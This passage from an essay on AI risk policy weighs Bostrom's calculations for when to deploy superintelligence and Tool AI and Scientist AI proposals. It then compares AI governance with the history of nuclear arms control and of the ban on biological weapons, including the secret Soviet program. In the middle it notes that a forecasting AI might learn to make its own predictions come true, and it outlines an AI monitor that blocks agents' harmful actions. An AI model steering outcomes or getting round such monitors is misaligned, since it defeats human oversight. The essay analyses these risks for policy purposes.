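| The system prevents only a tenth of deaths | 0.077%, or 1 in 1,300 |
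| Each prevented death gives 10 more years, while extinction costs each person 40 | 0.19%, or 1 in 520 |
| Extinction also prevents 8.2 billion future lives | 0.38%, or 1 in 260 |
| Extinction also prevents 10 million billion future lives | 1 in 160 million |

A smaller benefit is quite likely, at least in the first year, because even a very good drug designer needs factories, trials and a way to reach patients in poor countries. The final row uses Bostrom's old estimate of how many people might still live on Earth in the future, which Häggström cites as conservative. Even if each future life counted for a thousandth of a present one, the break-even point would be only about 1 in 160,000. Anyone who gives future people much weight will therefore find almost any avoidable risk too high.

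One reply is that AI systems could continue civilization after killing or displacing humans. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this argument and adds that an impartial utilitarian should count the AI systems' well-being too. This depends on AI systems being conscious and having lives worth living, and nobody knows whether they would. Even if they did, the people they replaced would still be dead, as the post acknowledges.

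People who count only their own survival can rationally accept more risk than the population as a whole. An 80-year-old with a 5 percent chance of dying this year would break even at a 5 percent risk of death from deployment. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier calculation of this kind, found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should be willing to accept more. This difference matters if a handful of executives make the decision.

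A year's wait would reduce the danger without removing it, so whether to wait depends on the size of the reduction. If a year of safety work lowered the risk from 10 percent to 9 percent, it would save 82 million lives on average, more than the 63 million lost by waiting. If it lowered the risk from 2 percent to 1.8 percent, it would save only about 16 million. A high risk therefore isn't enough to justify waiting if nobody has any idea how to reduce it.

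*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that experts' median forecasts of extinction from superintelligence are often around 5 percent. At that level, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it removed at least about a seventh of the risk. That reduction seems achievable if researchers spend the year intensively testing a finished system, but it might be hard to achieve if they mostly argue about hypothetical ones.

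Bostrom's waiting times also depend on the death rate he assumes. To give people an average of 40 more years, his basic model has 2.5 percent of them die each year. The actual rate is 0.77 percent because most people alive today are not yet old, and only near-term deaths matter over a short wait. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait under his formula is about eight months. With the actual death rate, it is about eleven years, or slightly less if one allows for the population getting older. His argument still holds, but it is a much weaker argument for hurrying.

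### Objections to calculating at all

Häggström asks the reader to imagine their family in a taxi approaching a rising drawbridge. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse, but at least the driver asked them, whereas AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

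Häggström admits that consent is hard to apply to a whole planet, because giving everyone a veto would stop nearly every large project. In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population and criticizes Bostrom for not discussing consent at all. Bostrom answers, in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that a surgical patient also makes the final decision, but it is still useful for somebody to work out the odds.

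But humanity, unlike a single patient, is made up of people with different interests. Bostrom himself says that old, sick and poor people have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. A majority vote would let some of these people set the risk for the others. No one has asked the dying whether they consent to a delay, either. The need for consent is a good reason to take the decision away from company executives, but it doesn't settle how voters should choose.

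Some critics object to how the calculation adds up lives. Bostrom notes that his risk figure could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 50 percent chance of killing everyone is equivalent to killing half of humanity for certain to give the other half very long lives. Most people would call the second option mass murder. Another critic in the online discussion observed that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to risk everything for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the present-people view as the whole of ethics and was only exploring what follows from it. Häggström is unimpressed by this defense because policymakers may remember the conclusion without the qualification.

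Extinction is also irreversible. If a pause turns out to be a mistake, the survivors can still end it, although they can't bring back the people who died during it. Bostrom warns that ending a pause may be hard, since a temporary pause could turn into a permanent ban. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during a pause, causing AI to advance dangerously fast afterward.

The most practical difficulty is that nobody can measure the probabilities. Acting on a break-even point of 0.77 percent requires distinguishing a 0.5 percent risk from a 1 percent risk. The safety tests that Bostrom imagines in one of his models usually couldn't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. The surveys cited in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* are no more precise. In data from more than 2,700 researchers, the share who saw at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe was between 38 and 51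 percent.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, conclude that the precautionary principle applies, meaning that people should evaluate a risk carefully before taking it when the possible harm is extreme and its likelihood unknown. Physicists went ahead with the first nuclear test in 1945 without entirely settling whether it could ignite the atmosphere. The principle leaves open how much evidence is enough, but a sensible starting point is Häggström's proposal that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy anything.

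### Giving up generality or autonomy

It may be possible to forgo superintelligence and still build useful AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes preventing the development of AI that is highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable all at once. He would still allow what he calls Tool AI, which lacks at least one of these properties. AlphaGo, for example, is extremely capable, but only at Go, and a bot that bids in auctions acts by itself but can do little else. Systems with two of the three properties would be more useful and more dangerous than those with fewer, and Aguirre would require much greater care with them.

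In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he argues that people would lose "surprisingly little". Biologists and doctors could use powerful specialized tools without an artificial scientist replacing them. The makers of any system that did act autonomously would have to guarantee limits on what it could do, give a numerical chance of failure, and justify that number. He hopes that mathematical proofs could eventually provide some of these guarantees, such as that a person can always shut a system down.

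Aguirre admits that cures for all diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost", but he says that almost everyone would still enjoy the benefits if humanity waited until general AI was safe. That is true of a one-year wait, but over twenty years, at the current rate, well over a billion people would die before benefiting.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues propose a general AI without agency, a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. A medical researcher could ask which experiment would best distinguish two explanations of a disease, then decide whether to run it.

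Even a system that only makes predictions could influence events. A forecast that a candidate will win might change how people vote, and a system rewarded for accurate forecasts might learn to make its own come true. Bengio and colleagues would therefore train the system toward a fixed objective that doesn't depend on its effects in the real world. Users could also ask it what would happen if it didn't exist. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to make such a system safer by bringing it closer to the single best solution to its training problem.

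The proposal does little to stop deliberate misuse, which requires hardly any autonomy from the AI. A user could also turn an adviser into something like an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next step and having ordinary software carry out each answer.

Many users would want to do that. Someone with a broken program would rather have an AI fix it than explain the fault, and agents that do this are already on the market, so a ban would take away something people already use. *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, another chapter of Aguirre's essay, describes how competition makes this worse. A chief executive whose rivals let AI make fast decisions would fall behind by studying every recommendation, and may end up clicking "yes, go ahead". Aguirre argues that governments would have to close the gates for everyone, because no company will willingly be the only one without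 agents.

Bengio and colleagues propose that, if people build agents anyway, a Scientist AI could estimate the chance that each action an agent proposed would cause serious harm, and block the action if the chance was too high. This might work well for an agent that is about to delete a hospital's records, since people have seen such accidents and can judge the estimate. For an action that might end civilization, there would be no past cases to check the estimate against, and somebody would still have to decide how high a chance was too high.

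## Nuclear weapons since 1945

In 1942, three years before the first nuclear explosion, American physicists were asking whether a nuclear weapon could destroy the world. Edward Teller, who later planned the 10-gigaton bomb, had suggested that the heat of an explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. This would release more heat and make more nitrogen fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Teller's colleagues on the Manhattan Project, the secret American program to build the bomb, had to decide whether to continue working on a weapon that might do unlimited harm.

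### Could a bomb ignite the air?

Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the bomb's design, went to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate and one of the project's leaders. Teller said in his recollections for Web of Stories that Compton took the danger seriously enough to make it a main argument for giving the designers a separate laboratory. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, thought the trip was unnecessary. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," he said in a 1982 interview that appears in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. He found unjustified assumptions in Teller's figures.

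Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin eventually wrote up the calculation in a report, LA-602. A nuclear fire can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy, so they compared the two rates. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three men assumed that almost every close collision would cause a reaction and that all the energy released would stay in the heated air. The main loss comes from fast electrons, which give off radiation in hot air. This radiation escapes because air is transparent to it.

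They called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". The fire could spread only if

energy lost ÷ energy gained < 1.

Even on their pessimistic assumptions, the ratio never fell below about 1.6, and it reached that level only above 100 billion degrees. Heating a ball of air 57 meters in radius that much would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tons of uranium or plutonium. The bomb in the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a larger fireball, electrons would also lose energy in collisions with light, through Compton scattering.

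Konopinski, Marvin and Teller nevertheless called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Their report dates from August 1946, a year after Trinity, so the people who went ahead with the test must have relied on earlier work. Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a later and bigger bomb, because the earlier conclusions had rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Those conclusions turned out to be right. In 1979, two physicists calculated that igniting the oceans would require a bomb of 20 million megatons and water with twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as it has.

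### Three in a million

The most famous figure, three in a million, comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. According to Nautilus, Compton had decided that the project should proceed only if the chance of vaporizing the world was lower than that, and the scientists' estimate supposedly met this limit. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the odds as one in three million, about nine times smaller, and reports Bethe's later reply that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere. LA-602 gives a ratio of energies, not a probability, so if Compton had an estimate, it must have come from somewhere else.

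If Compton did set a limit of three in a million, it was strict by today's standards. Scott Aaronson's limit for AI, 2 percent, is nearly 7,000 times higher. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths.

But probably no calculation could have met so low a limit, because the calculation itself might have been wrong. Suppose there was one chance in a thousand that it contained a serious mistake, and that if it did, the chance of ignition was one in a hundred. The overall risk would then have been at least ten in a million, however small the physicists' own figure was. Good physicists did make such mistakes. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing.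 Still, AI developers have nothing comparable to the Trinity physicists' calculation, which addressed a specific reaction and could use assumptions that exaggerated the danger.

Compton and his colleagues seem to have settled the matter among themselves. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that there was no evidence they had ever raised it with civilian leaders. They didn't consult the rest of the world's population either. One could defend this in wartime, because a public debate would have revealed the project to Germany. Buck reported Compton as saying that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, so he was at least weighing the bomb against a Nazi victory. But Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the test, and nobody seems to have reopened the question.

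Percy Bridgman, another Nobel laureate, did object the following year, when the United States was planning to explode a bomb underwater. He admitted that nuclear physics wasn't his field, but he thought the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe was very weak. He also worried that the public might turn against scientists who seemed careless about ending the world. His letter reached General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, but it isn't clear that it changed anything.

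### How many weapons states built

Once a single bomb no longer seemed able to kill everyone, governments built tens of thousands. The world's total peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986, according to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a count they keep up to date. At the start of 2026 it was about 12,187:

| State | Warheads available to the military | Total, including retired warheads |
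|---|---:|---:|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |
| World | 9,745 | 12,187 |

That is a fall of 83 percent, most of it in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended. The total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for use has begun to rise, by about 130 over 2025, according to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026). Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on missiles at high alert. In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes all nine states as modernizing their arsenals, with China expanding fastest.

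States left some designs unbuilt. One was Teller's 10-gigaton bomb, which would have been 200 times as powerful as the largest bomb ever tested, a Soviet device of about 50 megatons. It is a doubtful example of restraint, because no military had much use for it. A few ordinary hydrogen bombs can destroy any city, and a commander gains little from a weapon whose fallout would reach his own side.

The nuclear-powered cruise missile is a better but discouraging example. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay lists it among the weapons that the United States gave up because of risks and treaty commitments. Russia has since built one, the Burevestnik, and after several catastrophic failures tested it over a claimed 14,000 kilometers in October 2025. American restraint lasted for decades but did not stop Russia from pursuing the idea.

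### Why so few states have the bomb

In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so he had reason to stress the danger, but plenty of informed people shared his fear. Knowledge of how to build a bomb was spreading, and many industrial countries could have afforded one.

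Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs undertaken or considered, which suggests that roughly three quarters never produced a lasting arsenal. That proportion overstates how much restraint states have shown, because "considered" includes governments that did little more than commission a study. A state that completed its weapons and then gave them up is stronger evidence of restraint, and only South Africa has done that with weapons it built itself.

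South Africa had uranium mines, and in the 1970s its engineers developed their own process for enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari Desert. The Soviet Union and the United States both pressed the South African government not to use it. The government canceled the test but continued the program in secret. By 1989 it had six bombs and parts of a seventh.

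F. W. de Klerk became president that year and ordered the bombs dismantled. In 1991 South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and in 1993 de Klerk revealed the program to parliament. International inspectors then compared the remaining uranium with years of production records from the enrichment plant to check that no bomb was missing.

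By the time South Africa gave up its bombs, they had lost most of their purpose and become more of a burden than a benefit. Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, the Soviet threat was fading, and the government wanted to end its isolation. Many people also suspect that white leaders didn't want a Black majority government to inherit the weapons.

Sweden had more reason to keep going. It was neutral, so it had no formal promise of American protection, and the Soviet Union was just across the Baltic. Swedish scientists began studying nuclear weapons in 1945, and in the 1950s the head of the armed forces openly asked for them. But the governing Social Democrats were divided, with their women's federation firmly opposed, and the government put off a decision for years. Officers also began to worry that a bomb would use up money they needed for aircraft and tanks. The delay gave the bomb's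 opponents time to win without needing a dramatic vote to renounce it, and Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

Swedish planners also quietly expected Western help in a war, and formal American allies such as West Germany and Japan had explicit guarantees. Restraint by these countries has depended partly on other countries' nuclear weapons. SIPRI reports that several European states, including Germany, now want nuclear-sharing arrangements with France and Britain to supplement the American ones.

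Even with these qualifications, the record is much better than Kennedy feared, although five of today's nuclear states got the bomb after his warning.

### Why nobody has used one since Nagasaki

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 9, 1945. Deterrence is the simplest explanation, because a government that expects nuclear retaliation has a strong reason not to strike first. Deterrence probably explains much of the caution shown by the Soviet Union and the United States. It may also have helped in May 2025, when India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. According to SIPRI, both sides then took steps to avoid escalation.

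Deterrence is a weaker explanation for why nuclear states did not use the bomb against opponents that had no nuclear weapons. The United States fought to a stalemate in Korea and lost in Vietnam without using it. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 even though Britain was a nuclear power, apparently without expecting a nuclear reply. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that leaders and the public came to regard the use of nuclear weapons as abhorrent, whatever its military value. She uses records of private discussions, in which officials had less reason to try to appear moral. In 1953, for example, President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons. Because they wanted to remove the taboo, they are unlikely to have invented it to look good.

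Defenders of deterrence can reply that North Korea and North Vietnam had powerful allies, and that a nuclear attack on either might have drawn in the Soviet Union. Nuclear weapons were also poorly suited to some of these wars, because guerrillas in a jungle offer few targets worth an atomic bomb. Using one would also have set a precedent that other states might follow. A leader could act on these selfish reasons for restraint without feeling any revulsion at nuclear weapons.

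Surveys suggest that the public is less averse to using nuclear weapons than the word "taboo" implies. *Atomic Aversion* (2013), by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, asked Americans to imagine that terrorists had a nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria. About a fifth preferred a nuclear strike to a conventional one when both were equally likely to destroy the laboratory, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), by Sagan and Valentino, described a war in which the United States could either invade Iran, losing about 20,000 soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. Close to 60 percent of respondents approved of the bombing when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and nearly as many approved when it would kill 2 million.

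The surveys cover only one country, and respondents don't face a president's decision. They might also think differently after seeing pictures of the first burned city. But the results undermine the idea that public opinion would stop a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons. If there is a taboo, it is held mainly by the leaders, officials and officers who would have to carry out the decision, and most of them leave office within a few years.

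Eighty-one years without nuclear war are also weaker evidence of a low yearly risk than one might hope. If each year carried an independent 1 percent risk of nuclear use, the chance of avoiding it for all 81 years would be about 44 percent. With a 2 percent risk, it would still be about 20 percent. The record is therefore consistent with very reliable restraint, but also with moderate luck, and false alarms have created several occasions when luck was needed.

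### The treaty and its inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 and has 191 member states, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The treaty lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons for now but requires them to pursue disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

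The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that the other members keep their promise. Each state declares the amount and location of its nuclear material. Inspectors count and weigh the material, seal containers, install cameras, and take samples that can reveal whether a plant has enriched uranium beyond the declared level. They aim to detect any loss before anyone can turn the missing material into a bomb. The agency's rule of thumb is that a first bomb needs about 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The inspectors can't arrest anyone or seize anything, but if the figures don't add up, the agency's board can report the state to the UN Security Council.

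Iraq exposed the weakness of checking only what a state declares. It was a treaty member and inspectors visited it regularly, but after the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered a large secret weapons program, part of it at a site they had been visiting. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it give the agency more information and let inspectors visit undeclared places.

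In 1992, inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match their samples. Years of negotiation and a temporary freeze followed, but North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Better inspections wouldn't have solved the problem, because other governments already knew roughly what was happening and weren't willing to accept the consequences of stopping it.

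Some people want to copy this system for AI. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, cite the treaty and the IAEA among the models for a "pause button" that would restrict the computing power available for training dangerous models. Chips, like enriched uranium, are hard to make and handled by few organizations, so inspectors could count them. But the amount of uranium in a bomb changes slowly, while better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a given ability requires, so the threshold would move faster than any that nuclear inspectors have had to work with. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that any fixed limit would soon be out of date and suggest that experts revise it regularly.

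### Inspections and arms control in 2026

Iran is now the hardest test for the inspectors. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, and Iran hasn't let the IAEA back into the damaged ones since. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran's highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, remains unaccounted for. In the latest quarter, the agency inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. It is also increasingly worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran has declared but never let it inspect, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026).

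Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while it faces military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026). Western governments call this stonewalling, and Iran had a long record of poor cooperation before it was bombed. But the bombing has created a problem that will outlast this dispute. A government that opens its sites to inspectors may worry that it is also giving its enemies a list of targets. It will also notice that nobody has bombed North Korea, which expelled inspectors and built about 60 warheads.

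The quarrel helped wreck the treaty's five-yearly review in New York, which ended on May 22, 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a line stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The five recognized nuclear powers agreed on little else, but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) partly blames this resistance, along with the war. The treaty's legal obligations still stand, but the next review isn't until 2031, and states without nuclear weapons have less and less reason to believe that the nuclear powers will keep their promise to pursue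 disarmament.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Signed in 2010, it allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its main limits while the two sides negotiated, but President Donald Trump turned him down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* records that Russian officials then said they would respect the limits as long as the United States did.

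That informal promise is better than nothing, but much harder to check. In 2023 the two countries had already stopped exchanging the public data that the treaty required, and the treaty's expiry ended the official declarations altogether. Kristensen and Korda now have to estimate forces that the two governments once declared. Either side could add warheads to existing missiles fairly quickly, and with less information, each has more reason to suspect that the other is doing so.

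The American government wants a new agreement that includes China. China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller. It has about 620 warheads available for use, roughly a sixth as many as the United States. On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin acknowledged afterward that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it.

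## The bans on biological and chemical weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep their nuclear weapons for now, but the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons make no such exception. Almost every state has joined both. The biological treaty has no inspectors, while the chemical treaty has some of the most intrusive inspections that governments have ever accepted. Comparing the two is the closest thing to a historical experiment on whether inspections matter, although the weapons and the periods also differ.

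Before these treaties there was only the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited using such weapons in war. States could still make and store them, and both superpowers did.

### Nixon gives up germ weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would stop developing biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its work to defense. He asked for nothing from the Soviet Union in return. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, calls the announcement "highly unusual and unanticipated". The U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the order issued that day, required officials to stop speaking of "chemical and biological warfare" as one subject and to refer separately to a chemical warfare program and a biological research program.

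Nixon said publicly that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. Few governments have given up a weapon even partly because its harm might have no limit. But his advisers doubted that germs were much use in battle, since they act slowly and depend on the weather. The United States could also rely on nuclear weapons for deterrence. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire remembered him saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." A rich country also had little to gain from showing poorer ones how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

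Politics also played a part. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* describes growing protests, at home and abroad, over American use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. The weapons Nixon had given up were ones the army wasn't using. He ended its use of defoliants in 1970 but let it continue using tear gas.

### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, because talks that also covered chemical weapons were making no progress. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. According to Leitenberg, the two countries removed a ban on research and the provisions for on-site inspection from the British draft.

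The result was the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. They may keep dangerous microbes for peaceful or protective purposes, such as testing a vaccine, so the same stock can be legal or illegal depending on what its owner intends. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

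This was less naive than it sounds, because the United States had already given up its program and lost almost nothing by signing the treaty. American officials also thought that a country that cheated would gain only a weapon of doubtful value. They don't seem to have expected anyone to cheat on the scale that the Soviet Union did.

### The secret program

At the end of 1971, with the treaty nearly ready, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons program, which dated from 1928. It planned to improve the weapons with genetic engineering, which Western scientists were then inventing.

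*Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025) puts the size of the Soviet biological weapons program at 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 staff. Nearly half the staff worked for Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business and did make some medicines. Leitenberg adds that at least seven or eight factories were kept ready for war and could together have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

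Keeping 65,000 people quiet took a lot of organization. Managers recruited young scientists for seemingly ordinary research and told them not to talk to colleagues in neighboring laboratories. The best of them later learned that they were in a secret weapons program, supposedly to defend the country against an American one. One vomited within minutes of hearing this. Only people with an even higher clearance learned that the work was offensive. Smithson, who interviewed more than a hundred of the program's scientists, found that many objected to the work but were afraid to quit. They had no free press or independent court to turn to, and the KGB, the Soviet secret police, watched them constantly. The first senior scientist to escape, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in October 1989, more than 17 years after his government signed the treaty.

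### Sverdlovsk

The program had already had one very public accident in April 1979, when maintenance workers at a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a large industrial city in the Urals, failed to replace a filter. Anthrax spores escaped into the air, and people in the city began dying. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, put the deaths at 68 or more. Soviet reports gave 66, and witnesses about 105. The exact number may be impossible to establish because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*.

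Soviet officials blamed the anthrax outbreak on contaminated meat. American intelligence analysts didn't believe them, partly because satellite pictures showed roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the military site. But Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned for the ban on biological weapons, thought the Soviet explanation was plausible, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

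He had some good reasons. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The American government had also accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and that accusation had been discredited. Without access to the city, outsiders had to choose between the accounts of two governments, neither of which was neutral.

Meselson finally got into Sverdlovsk in 1992, and his team compared a map of where the victims had been with wind records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from the military site, and that livestock had died farther along the same line. The evidence was conclusive, but it came 15 years after the outbreak. Inspectors with a right to visit promptly could have examined the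 autopsies and weather records in 1979.

### Why Moscow broke the ban

The documents on the Soviet decision are still secret, so historians rely heavily on interviews with people who worked in the program. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces much of the pressure to scientists who weren't especially interested in weapons. Soviet leaders had suppressed genetics for decades in favor of the theories of Trofim Lysenko, a crank agronomist whom Stalin admired, and by 1970 Soviet biology was far behind. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the leadership, apparently saw weapons as the way to get money for catching up. He is quoted as saying that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The quotation may be apocryphal, but nearly all the program's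 former scientists thought his influence had been decisive.

Ovchinnikov found an ally in General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing program and needed a reason to keep it. Some officials in the defense ministry considered germ weapons pointless now that the country had so many nuclear ones. Officials in Washington had accepted much the same argument, but Smirnov and Ovchinnikov defeated it in Moscow because they could say that genetic engineering would make the weapons far better and that the Americans were surely working on it already.

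Many Soviet officials suspected that Nixon was lying. In August 1972, the Soviet health minister toured the former American weapons laboratories, which were becoming a cancer research center, and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told weapons scientists in regular briefings that the American program continued. The usual story was that the Americans had closed the military laboratories and moved the work to companies and universities.

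American agencies had encouraged this suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the army fed false information about chemical and biological weapons to Soviet intelligence. After Nixon's announcement, they had a double agent claim that the United States still had a secret biological program. The White House and the CIA heard about this only in 1971, and the messages stopped that summer.

How much harm the messages did is uncertain. Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history called the operation "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief in American cheating, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from his interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the messages hadn't affected the decision. Soviet intelligence never found a site for the imaginary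 American program, and Zilinskas thinks its most senior officers must have known that the real one had ended. Many of the scientists and generals probably did believe the Americans were cheating, but the belief was also very convenient for anyone who wanted the program anyway.

Nixon's restraint was real, but he couldn't prove it to people who had reason to doubt him. Inspections would have made it harder for the Soviet Union to cheat and for the KGB to claim that the Americans were cheating.

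Finally, the Soviet leaders expected to get away with it. Keeping the weapons secret meant they couldn't deter anyone, but the planners seem to have wanted them for fighting a major war, probably in Europe or against China. According to Leitenberg, the delivery systems couldn't have reached any part of the continental United States except Alaska.

### Admission and denial

Even Pasechnik's defection didn't end the deception. In January 1990, the Soviet foreign ministry suggested telling the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation and exchanging some information. The defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict everything the government had said about never having had biological weapons. By then, admitting to even one accident would have exposed nearly two decades of lies. The foreign ministry backed down, as Kremlin papers published in *Cracking open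 the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show.

The American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest that May. Western leaders and officials had raised the matter as many as 15 times by July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev, who was then negotiating deep cuts in other weapons, repeatedly denied that the program existed.

Boris Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region during the outbreak. As president of Russia, he privately admitted the violation to President George H. W. Bush in February 1992 and said publicly in May, "We are still deceiving you, Mr. Bush." In September, Russia promised to let American and British experts into its military laboratories. Russian negotiators then dragged out the talks until they ended in 1996. Foreign aid helped convert many of the civilian facilities, and visitors could confirm the change. But the three main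 military laboratories never opened, so nobody outside Russia can say for certain that the Soviet program ended. Under Vladimir Putin, officials went back to saying that it had been purely defensive.

### The failed inspection protocol

In 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to add checks that the treaty lacked. Members would have declared certain laboratories, accepted visits to them and allowed investigations of suspicious sites. On July 25, 2001, the United States rejected the draft and the talks collapsed (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*).

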